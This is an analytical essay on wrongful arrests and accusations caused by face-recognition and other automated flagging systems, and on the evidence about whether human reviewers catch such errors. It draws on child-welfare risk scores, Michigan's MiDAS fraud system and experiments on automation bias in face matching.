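Waters's office made a similar mistake in 2025, in a case with two witnesses. A man reported that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met outside a Jacksonville supermarket. The office ran the security footage through its software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85% match". Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reported that Richardson lived nearly 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina.

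The buyer and the buyer's brother both picked Richardson from a line-up. Prosecutors considered the face match and the two identifications enough for probable cause, and a judge agreed, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*.

The sheriff's office denies that the face match decided the case. It points out that both witnesses had spent about half an hour with the seller, which would normally make an identification fairly strong. But the software had selected the man they identified because he resembled the seller, so even witnesses who remembered the seller well could have picked him by mistake. Police needed evidence that didn't depend on his face, such as where he was that day. Richardson says they never contacted him or checked whether he was in Florida.

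Richardson's work timesheets showed that he was in North Carolina when the seller handed over the car. His lawyer produced them, and prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026. By then Richardson had spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. He told Action News Jax that he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

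### Angela Lipps and Kimberlee Williams

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the cards through Clearview AI, a commercial face-search tool. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that the tool returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee.

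Even a perfect match could not have shown that Lipps was the thief, because a thief can put anyone's photograph on a fake card. The banks' security footage showed the thief, but Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with it, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*.

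Payne (2026) describes a similar case in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Jacksonville police arrested a father, called "Nick", in a child-sex sting. The software had correctly recognised him in the suspect's photographs, but the suspect was an impostor using his pictures. Nick was jailed for a night and spent $45,000, and a court separated him from his children.

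Lawyers for Lipps say an investigator in West Fargo reviewed her face match and declined to seek a warrant because no other evidence supported it. Detective Lucas Heck in Fargo did get a warrant. Her lawyers also say Lipps has a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage lacked, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. No witness at the banks had identified her, and she lived about 1,200 miles away, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Because the two investigators made opposite decisions about the same match, the software alone cannot explain the arrest.

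US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She left jail 163 days later, on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The match may not account for all of that time, because Gulf News reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also concerned probation violations in an unrelated matter. She says she had lost her house, car and belongings by the time she got home.

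In March 2026, Zibolski apologised for his department's mistakes, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). It is less clear whether Lipps herself got an apology, because six days later Reason ran the headline *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). The interim chief who followed Zibolski told A&E that the first investigation "could have been more complete" and that the department had since adopted a formal policy on face recognition.

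Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September. Both deny breaking the law and claim immunity, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The city admits that it had no written policy on face recognition and gave its officers no training in it. It also argues that other agencies ran the searches and that any fault lies with Lipps or parties it does not control.

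Kimberlee Williams's earlier case resembles Lipps's. Police arrested her in Oklahoma in June 2021 on a Maryland warrant after a face search wrongly linked her to bank fraud. According to Eurasia Review, her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland, and she spent six months in jail before the case collapsed. Checking where she was on the dates of the fraud might have cleared her before anyone asked for a warrant.

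Later checks were unlikely to catch the mistake. Police who arrest someone for another state don't normally reinvestigate the crime. An extradition court mainly checks whether the prisoner is the person named in the warrant, and Williams, Lipps and Richardson all were, because a detective had wrongly named them. Police arrested Dillon in the state that charged him, and he got out the next day, while the other three waited months. Their time in jail seems to have depended more on whether they were arrested in another state than on the strength of the evidence.

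### When officers have better evidence in hand

In September 2023, software at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a secure Nevada driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer, Richard Jager, called his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. Jager suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the licensing office, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

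Jager trusted the match and looked for a way to explain away the documents. He has since testified that the arrest should never have happened. A detective later compared Killinger with body-camera footage of the banned man and saw that they were different people. Court records show that her superiors ordered her not to write a report, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The casino has settled with Killinger, and his lawyers have asked the judge to hold the city liable without a jury trial.

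Guards at the casino had good reason to doubt the alerts. The casino's security director said about 10% were false positives, while a former guard said up to half were and that colleagues joked about the errors. Neither figure comes from a controlled count, but at either rate an officer should expect to encounter wrongly flagged people regularly.

A detective in Florence, Kentucky, ran a face search on a man who had tried to cash a suspicious cheque, and concluded that he was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. In the criminal complaint, the detective wrote only that he had found Osorio's mugshot "using investigative tools", according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. Osorio spent 15 days in custody in January 2025, and in March a grand jury failed to catch the mistake and indicted him. Prosecutors dropped the case in May because he could show that he had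 been at work in Nebraska. He is now suing the detective.

### Taki Allen and the crisp packet

A weapon alert leaves much less time for checks than a face match. On 20 October 2025, 17-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside his high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice when an AI camera system flagged the Doritos bag in his pocket as a gun. Police arrived within moments. Officers drew their weapons, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, and found the crumpled bag.

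Lungu and Johnson blame both the software and "the human decisions that followed", but they do not say who looked at the image before police set off. In their account, police cleared Allen by searching him, after they had already pointed guns at him. In Oviedo, dispatchers warned the officer that the object might be a band instrument before he found the student. People can still prevent harm after an alert has gone out if they keep checking it and can reach the officers in time.

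### How many wrongful arrests there have been

By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 people in the United States police had wrongly arrested since 2019 because of a false face match. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put the number at at least 16 in September, according to Attack of the Fanboy, which cited a Fox News report. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Action News Jax that most of those arrested are people of colour and that Black people are the largest group.

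No one knows how many face searches American police run or how many arrests follow, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate. The count is also incomplete, because a case becomes known only if the person learns that police used a face search, can prove they were elsewhere, and finds an interested lawyer or journalist. The detective in Osorio's case used a vague phrase to hide the search, and Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU says that some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. A wrongly matched person who lives near the crime scene and was home alone that evening might never clear their name.

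Cases also take years to become public. The first public reports of Kimberlee Williams's arrest came almost five years after it happened. For Christopher Gatlin, whom St. Louis police arrested in August 2021, the delay was nearly three and a half years. Some wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 will probably not become public until around 2030.

The total also depends on what counts as a wrongful arrest. Nick may not belong in it, because the software identified him correctly. The ACLU's complaint does not name Killinger in its list of earlier cases, and Killinger's lawyers allege that Reno police have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches. If there were 2,000 such arrests and one in a hundred involved the wrong person, that would be 20 people in one city, more than the national count.

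### What police say they gain

The British Home Office says live face recognition helped London's Metropolitan Police find people in cases associated with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to Eurasia Review. Western Australia's police reported 122 arrests from their trial. Reno's officers thought so highly of the casino's software that they asked the casino to help them identify suspects, according to court filings by the city's lawyers.

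Some of those 962 people had probably avoided police for a long time, and finding them is a benefit. But the figure does not show how many the police would have found anyway, or how many arrests led to a conviction. It is also not directly comparable with the American cases, because the London cameras mostly look for people police have already identified, and an officer can stop the person and check. In Dillon's case, the software supplied the suspect's name, and eight months passed before any officer met him.

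The nearest British figure for American-style searches comes from the national database, on which police run more than 25,000 searches a month, or at least 300,000 a year. This figure measures only how often police use the tool. As a hypothetical example, if one search in 10,000 led to the arrest of an innocent person and one in 100 identified an offender whom police would otherwise have missed, 300,000 searches would lead to 30 arrests of innocent people and identify 3,000 offenders a year. To calculate the real rates, police would have to record what happened after each search, including when the candidate turned out to be innocent.

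## The case for leaving the final decision to experts

People who work with trafficking detectors want more human review, even though detectives, prosecutors and judges all had a chance to stop the wrongful arrests described above and didn't. Participants in the Oxford and Nottingham interviews strongly recommended keeping a person involved. Moyo and colleagues say it is crucial to include domain experts in final decisions because false positives can have severe consequences.

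Their recommendation combines two jobs for experts. One is to label data and correct the model's output so that the model makes fewer mistakes in future. The other is to decide whether anyone acts on a flag. Only the second job helps a person the software has already flagged. The interviews did not test how well experts make that decision, so the recommendation rests on experience and several independent arguments.

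### What an expert might add

An expert may have facts that the model lacks. Advert-screening software has the text and the pictures, while an officer can ring the number, look up earlier complaints or visit the address. These extra facts help only if the reviewer can get them and has time to look for them, and if they distinguish the guilty from the innocent. In trafficking cases, they often don't. The British officers described earlier spoke to the victims in person and still missed the coercion.

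A reviewer who has no more information than the software can still improve its results if the two make different errors. In the first worked example, the software produced 900 correct flags and 9,990 false positives. Suppose a reviewer keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 20% of the false positives. That leaves 810 correct flags and 1,998 false positives, and precision rises from 8% to 29%. If the reviewer instead learned the same warning signs as the software, and so keeps 80% of the false positives, 7,992 of them remain alongside the 810 correct flags. Precision then rises only from 8% to 9%, and the review still loses 90 real cases.

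So a reviewer's general skill matters less than their skill on the cases the model gets wrong. An expert who is right about 95% of all adverts could still be wrong about most of the flagged ones, if the features that cause the software's errors also mislead people. Experts also disagree with one another about adverts. Tong and colleagues found low agreement between their annotators and two police officers.

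A third argument is that experts can give reasons for their decisions and answer for them. Moyo and colleagues want tools to explain their results so that experts can judge how reliable a result is and police can justify a decision in court if they have to. They also want audit trails that record who used a tool and how, because some participants feared that users might stalk former partners with it. Explanations and audit trails help someone find a mistake and the person who made it, though they don't make a decision correct. They work only if reviewers write down their real reasons and someone outside the organization can read them. The Kentucky detective who credited "investigative tools" with finding his suspect gave others nothing to check, and a bank analyst's reasons usually stay inside the bank.

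Experts can also choose a milder response than the label suggests. A gun alert at a school implies sending armed police, but a reviewer who isn't sure could phone the school first. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, describe an American child protection agency where a team that decides against an investigation can still send a family visitor or offer voluntary help. A mistake then does less harm to an innocent family. But the reviewer must have such options, and they must be as mild as they sound. A welfare check on a migrant sex worker, for example, may be harsher than it sounds. A reviewer with a mild option may also use it on people they would otherwise have left alone.

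### Santander's analysts

The bank Santander relies mainly on the argument about facts. Its software, from ThetaRay, searches millions of transactions for unusual patterns. Stephen Jennings, who runs transaction monitoring at the bank, told The Fuller Project that the tool can't determine by itself whether activity is genuine. For each alert, a team of roughly 17 people looks at the customer as a whole and asks, in his words, "does this add up?"

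Jennings says the bank would not have noticed the man with the airline and Vivastreet payments without the software. Analysts then had to decide whether the combination of payments had an ordinary explanation. The case is a good example of people and software doing different jobs, but it is a single success that the bank chose to talk about. Jennings didn't say how many innocent customers the team cleared or how many it reported by mistake, and one would need both numbers to judge the team.

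The size of the team also limits how long analysts can spend on each alert. Seventeen analysts who each work seven hours a day have 119 hours between them. With hypothetical volumes of 500 and 5,000 alerts a day, they could spend about 14 minutes on each alert in the first case and less than a minute and a half in the second. In 14 minutes, an analyst can read an account history and notice that a customer runs a travel business, but cannot find out whether his girlfriend keeps her own earnings. Anjali Mazumder, who leads work on AI and human rights at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told The Fuller Project that a flagged risk needs further investigation, probably offline and in person.

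### What investigators want from their tools

Eleven experts tried the prototype of *MULTI-CASE*, the police analysis software, in a three-hour session with researchers from the University of Konstanz. They included a retired commander of special police forces, an investigator of organised crime, a criminologist, an ethics adviser and several engineers. The researchers were surprised that the two police experts and the ethics adviser wanted interactive tools to miss fewer cases but automated ones to raise fewer false positives.

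The retired commander reasoned that someone can check a false positive by hand, while a false negative is missed. The ethics adviser replied that false positives are worse for innocent people, but added that missing a case can also be very bad if it puts others in extreme danger.

The commander's argument holds only if a person checks the results before they cause harm. He said that a person always verifies them before a prosecution, but a search, a frozen account or a night in jail like Dillon's can come earlier. One of the researchers who tried the software said that, from a legal perspective, an automated error can make an innocent person part of an investigation.

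These experts did not think people were especially reliable. The commander called many humans selective and inherently biased, and said people who read thousands of pages or watch weeks of video make more mistakes as they grow frustrated. The ethics adviser thought a well-verified and accurate system could be fairer than an arbitrary human. The experts still wanted a person to decide, mainly because automated systems can rarely provide a rigorous chain of evidence.

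Another observation from the session weakens the case for letting investigators' tools flag more people. The experts tended to take plausible results at face value, roughly as they would believe a colleague, and they got annoyed when software asked them to confirm things that seemed obvious. A tool with a low threshold needs a reviewer who doubts plausible results and confirms obvious ones hundreds of times. But a session with eleven people sharing one workstation can only show what experts say they want, and this one did not measure how many errors they would catch.

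### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

The strongest field evidence for expert review comes from a computer fault in a tool that scores the risk to children. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the tool in August 2016 at its child welfare hotline, where staff decide whether a call about possible neglect or abuse should lead to an investigation of the family. For more than a year, the tool showed staff wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen, and looked at what staff did.

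The tool draws on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records for everyone connected with a call. One model estimates the chance that the child will be removed from the home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the same child. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the family. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves.

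The fault was in the database queries, some of which returned zero when the real value was not zero, so a parent with a long history could look like one with none. Some inputs also differed for legitimate reasons, such as staff later naming a different person as the suspected perpetrator. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right.

The researchers left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, since staff had no choice about those. That left 11,802 calls, many of them about several children.

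| Cases | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases, both before and after the tool arrived | about 45% |
| Shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Should have been mandatory, whatever the screen showed | 71% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15, all other cases | about 30% |

Staff were less likely to follow a mandatory label when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory label and 57% of those whose label was wrong. The difference between correct and wrong labels is larger than nine percentage points, because the 66% includes the wrong labels. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, for example, staff investigated 69% of the families with correct ones.

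Still, they investigated more than half of the families that a working tool would not have labelled mandatory, well above their usual rate of 45%. Not all of those investigations were mistakes. A "wrong" score here is one that differed on screen from the model's proper result, and a family whose correct score was 17 may have needed a visit just as much as one with 18.

Staff did much better with scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, they investigated about twice as often as they did for other families with displayed scores in that range. Investigators then accepted more than half of those families for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have found real problems. Among families that should have had the mandatory label, staff were as likely to investigate when the displayed removal score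 was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared correctly.

Somewhat to their surprise, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except among the highest scores. This may be because a caller's description or an old file can give staff a definite reason to worry, whatever the score, but almost nothing in a file can prove that a child is safe. Needing a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged some staff from overriding a high score.

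A wrongly high score corresponds to a false positive in crime detection, so the study supports expert review more as a way to catch missed cases than as a way to protect innocent people. Innocence, like safety, is probably hard to prove. An analyst may find a reason to suspect a customer the software ignored, but has trouble finding a document that shows a flagged customer is not a trafficker.

It's also unclear whether staff noticed that the scores were wrong. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58% of the families that would have qualified for the mandatory label. A person who relies mostly on the call and the file, and gives the score little weight, will correct for a faulty score without suspecting that it's wrong. That would still be a benefit of expert review, and perhaps the most dependable kind, because it doesn't require the expert to notice the error.

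But the case for expert review depends on experts being able to do the job without the machine. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these staff had all learned to screen calls before the score was introduced, and wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Staff could also still open the original records, so if a faulty query left a parent's history out of the model's data, they could find it in the county's system. A trafficking detector that has learned to flag massage parlours too readily makes a different kind of error, because the reviewer has no correct version of the advert to look up.

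The tool also showed only a score, without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs could have either helped staff spot the fault or made them trust the summary and stop reading the records. They could not test which using historical data.

### Later evidence from child protection

In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) returned to the Allegheny office and examined what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They assumed that every child with a high score would have been investigated.

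| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (estimate) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff investigated fewer children of both races and more than halved the gap between them. This is better evidence about false positives than the computer fault, because it shows that staff declined to act on many high scores. But it doesn't show that they declined the right ones. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it (51.0% against 46.5%). After the county sent them corrected data, they found that staff using the tool were more accurate (50.4% against 48.4%). They no longer think one can say which is more accurate.

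Better data might not settle the question, because the tool predicts whether a child will go into foster care, and an investigation can itself lead to foster care. The decision to investigate therefore affects the outcome that researchers use to judge it. Staff also told the researchers that they weren't trying to predict foster care.

Human reviewers don't always make a tool's results fairer. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. These overrides widened a racial gap. An override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether review works, because overrides can correct errors or add them.

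Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, at the agency whose milder options I described above. Teams of about five social workers meet there every weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20, which they were free to ignore. They looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions about these families.

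When the teams could see the score, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% compared with the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. They didn't simply choose the families with the highest scores. Their written notes suggest that they no longer had to search through family history, so they talked more about things the score left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently. The benefit was greatest in complicated cases, including those where the team had said it was unsure.

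This is good evidence for giving experts a tool, but the case for expert review depends on whether a tool works better with experts than without them. For legal and practical reasons, the study could not include a group of families for whom the algorithm alone decided. Grimon and Mills therefore had to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that teams with the score would probably have done better on both child safety and fairness. One reason they suggest is that the algorithm ranked children by risk, while the teams seem to have had the better aim of finding children whom an investigation would help.

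The same could apply to trafficking. A score can at best estimate the probability that a woman is a victim, while an experienced caseworker can ask whether a police visit would make her safer. But Santander's analysts and Jacksonville's detectives work under very different conditions from five colleagues who discuss every family together, and Grimon and Mills think this group setting may have contributed to the success.

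### Michigan's fraud findings

Data from Michigan come closer than the child protection studies to measuring how often accusations are wrong with and without staff review. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify people who had supposedly lied to get benefits. The system also decided many cases and imposed penalties without any review by agency staff.

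Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases and was wrong in 93% of those the state had reviewed by then. The state had reviewed 22,427 cases at that point, according to the Associated Press (2017). Dale (2023), writing as director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, still used the 93% figure in a letter to state auditors. The final review covered more cases and found a somewhat lower rate. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases that the computer settled and cases that it referred to an investigator.

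| | Settled by the computer | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Michigan reversed 70% of the unemployment fraud findings, about 44,000 in total, and said it was refunding $20.8 million, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

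Human review may have cut the error rate in half, but the table can't establish that, because nobody assigned cases to its two columns at random. The computer may have settled the cases with the least information and referred those with more. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that "staff involvement" also included contact with the claimant, and a claimant who replies gives the investigator facts that the computer never had.

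A larger gap in the figures is that they cover only people who received a penalty, so they leave out the wrong flags that investigators caught and dropped. Suppose 85% of the flags that reached investigators were wrong, the same rate as for the other flags. Investigators who kept every real case of fraud would then have had to throw out about 86% of the wrong flags to bring the share of wrong final findings down to 44%, which would be excellent work. At the other extreme, they threw out nothing, and the flags they received were more accurate to begin with. The table is consistent with both, and only the number of dropped flags could show which is right.

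In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They were false positives for fraud, but some of them did owe money. The table leaves out 4,955 cases that people had already taken through appeals.

Despite these limits, it is reasonably clear that a second review reversed 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had worked on. Halfway through that review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals of findings that involved staff to one method of calculating wages.

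Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and honestly claims benefits for the remaining eight. The agency's method would show her earning $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so she would appear to have hidden work while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method. By then, it accounted for about a third of all the staff-involved findings that the agency had rechecked, including those it upheld.

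An investigator who used the same averaged wages as the computer would reach the same wrong answer, however carefully they worked. Experts often make the same errors as the machine because the organization they work for gives them the same data and rules, which weakens the argument that their errors are different. The agency began reversing these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often didn't do, so a few of the reversals may have cleared people who had cheated.

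In another 15% of the reversals, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reached the claimant and learned something new. These cases illustrate the argument about extra facts, although the agency asked years too late. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of appealed agency decisions of all kinds, and the agency said that hearings often bring out facts that nobody had given it before. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the agency's overall error rate was probably lower than 41%.

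The agency says that it stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015 and that only trained staff have decided them since. But in May 2016, Michigan Public (2016) reported that many people involved in the process doubted that a human was checking every flag. It quoted John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal group in Detroit, who said that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". By 2021, human review of every fraud accusation was required, but a lawyer quoted in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) was still getting daily calls from people whose problems with MiDAS resembled the old ones.

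## Why reviewers confirm the machine's mistakes

Michigan's investigators used the same averaged wages as the computer, so careful work could still lead them to the same wrong answer. Reviewers also confirm wrong flags when they could have spotted the mistake themselves. Most experiments on this use faces or medical scans, where researchers know the right answers, unlike with most trafficking adverts.

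### The reviewer's arithmetic

In the first worked example, a reviewer who keeps 90% of the 900 correct flags and rejects 80% of the 9,990 wrong ones confirms 810 real cases and 1,998 innocent ones, a precision of 29%. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. If it reduces the share of wrong flags the reviewer rejects to 50%, the reviewer confirms 4,995 innocent cases and precision falls to 14%.

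The work is also slow and monotonous. At ten minutes a flag, checking all 10,890 takes 1,815 hours, roughly a year for one full-time employee, and about 1,665 of those hours are spent on innocent cases. A manager who wants to save money will probably start by cutting the time spent on each flag.

### Training and years in the job

Passport offices use face search to catch people who apply under a false name. The software compares each new photograph with existing passports, and an officer looks through the closest matches. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people do this, using real Australian passport photographs and the software that passport officers used at work. Participants saw an applicant's face above eight lookalikes that the software had picked from more than a million images. They had 18 seconds to say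 which of the eight, if any, was the applicant. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant in place of one lookalike.

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff scored slightly below 50%, the score anyone would have got by answering "not there" every time. They did this badly even though they had been in the job for 8.2 years on average and passport officers check about 60 such lists a day. Those with longer service did no better than newcomers. The same research group had reported a similar result a year earlier in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014). Officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs.

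The specialist examiners missed the applicant about as often as everyone else. Their advantage came from picking the wrong face less often. A detective reviewing a police face search needs the same skill to avoid identifying an innocent person as the suspect.

The examiners may have done better than the review staff for reasons other than training. They had received more of it, but they also spent more of the day comparing faces, worked alongside other specialists and may have heard more often whether they were right. Some may have had a talent for the work and stayed in the job for that reason. Individual passport officers scored from 20% to 85%, so talent could explain much of the difference, and seven examiners are too few to separate its effect from that of training. White and colleagues add that nobody had validated the existing training guidelines, and that some of the recommended methods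 had failed to improve accuracy in tests.

There is weak evidence from Germany that training helps. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite a study by Wirth and Carbon in which German passport officers did better than novices, but those who had served longest did worse. That would make sense if their initial training helped and then wore off. Experience without good training or feedback seems to help very little in this task.

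### Following the machine's answer

White's participants had to choose from a list, but other software gives a verdict, which itself changes what people think they see. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave volunteers a paper survey with twelve difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343 volunteers. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that a computer or, in another version, a human had made this decision. Each pair had the "same person" label in half of those surveys and the "different people" label in the other half, so the researchers could measure the effect of the label alone.

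| Label on the pair | Different people wrongly judged to be the same |
|---|---|
| "Different people" | 17% |
| No label | 19% |
| "Same person" | 25% |

If a "same person" label had the same effect in the worked example, the reviewer would confirm 25% of the wrong flags instead of 19%, which is about 600 more innocent cases.

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate how well people distinguish matching faces from non-matching ones from how much likeness they require before saying "same". People required less likeness when the label was "same person" than when it was "different people", but the labels had no reliable effect on how well they distinguished the faces. This suggests that the labels did not make people look less closely. A machine's answer can also change how much likeness a reviewer requires, so telling reviewers to pay more attention may do little good.

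Reviewers may follow the machine even when told to ignore it. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with labels that were correct on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. According to a later summary, participants followed the labels even though the researchers had told them not to. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks covered part of the faces. Blurred security camera pictures might have a similar effect. If so, detectives would trust the software most on the pictures where it is least reliable.

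Doctors also confirm AI mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and gave them deliberately wrong AI suggestions for 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Expertise offered some protection here, unlike years of service at the passport office, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong.

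Some studies find much less automation bias, or none. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected for many scores that were too low. In experiments on predictions of teachers' performance, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert when other evidence contradicted the prediction. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A reviewer who does this will confirm more wrong flags on the groups that the software may already flag too often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

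### Hurry and fatigue

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-matching system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs, so it was wrong on six. To make these errors realistic, they chose pairs on which real software had been least certain.

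Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs when they had two seconds per pair, compared with 14.8% when they had ten. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, its answer reduced the number of correct responses by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant, and there were only two such pairs at each speed. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier test, found no significant effects. So people in a hurry rely more on the machine, but it is still unproven whether they also accept more of its errors.

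These figures make the 50% in the worked example look plausible. If a reviewer who rejects 80% of wrong flags when working alone had the same proportional loss as Hua's participants, that rate would fall to between 44% and 55%. The comparison is rough, because three of the six errors were wrong "different" answers and all six were on hard pairs.

Participants gave in to the system mostly when they were unsure. When the system was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer in 33% of cases if they had first marked it as a guess, but in only 7% if they had marked it as definite. A reviewer judging whether a stranger's advert conceals coercion will seldom feel certain.

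Hua's participants had good reason to defer to the system. They were right 65.3% of the time on their own and would have done far better by accepting everything it told them. A reviewer of crime flags may reason in the same way from a figure that doesn't justify deferring. The software in the worked example classifies about 99% of the million cases correctly, but about 92% of its flags are wrong. To an analyst who has heard only the first figure, accepting the flags could seem well justified.

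There is less detail on fatigue. Fysh and Bindemann cite experiments in which accuracy fell considerably over a single long session, specifically on pairs that showed two different people, so tired participants increasingly accepted false matches. If the same happens in police work, reviewers are more likely to accept a wrong match at the end of a shift.

### When the thing to find is rare

People tend to miss things they seldom encounter. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants looked for mismatched pairs of photographs, which showed two different people. Participants missed about 25% of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only 10% were.

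This effect should protect innocent people where the software is usually wrong and endanger them where it is usually right. In the trafficking example, only one flag in twelve is correct. Real victims are rare among the flagged adverts, and an analyst who has just cleared eleven harmless ones will be inclined to clear the twelfth. About 97% of the alerts in Western Australia's trial were correct, so an officer who checked them saw about one wrong match for every 31 correct ones and was liable to miss it. As a face matcher improves, its remaining errors may get harder for a person to catch, partly because they are so rare.

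The way software presents its answer can make this worse. Mueller and colleagues showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed two different people, along with the output of a real face matcher. One group of 54 saw the matcher's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were equally good at distinguishing matching pairs from mismatched ones. But the second group became more inclined to say "match", a shift already visible in the first quarter of the test, and so missed more of the mismatched pairs. They also became equally confident about all pairs, while those who saw the score were less confident when it was close to the threshold.

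The software in that experiment made no mistakes, so the experiment measured how people use a good system when mismatches are rare, not how many false positives they would have caught.

### No news of their own mistakes

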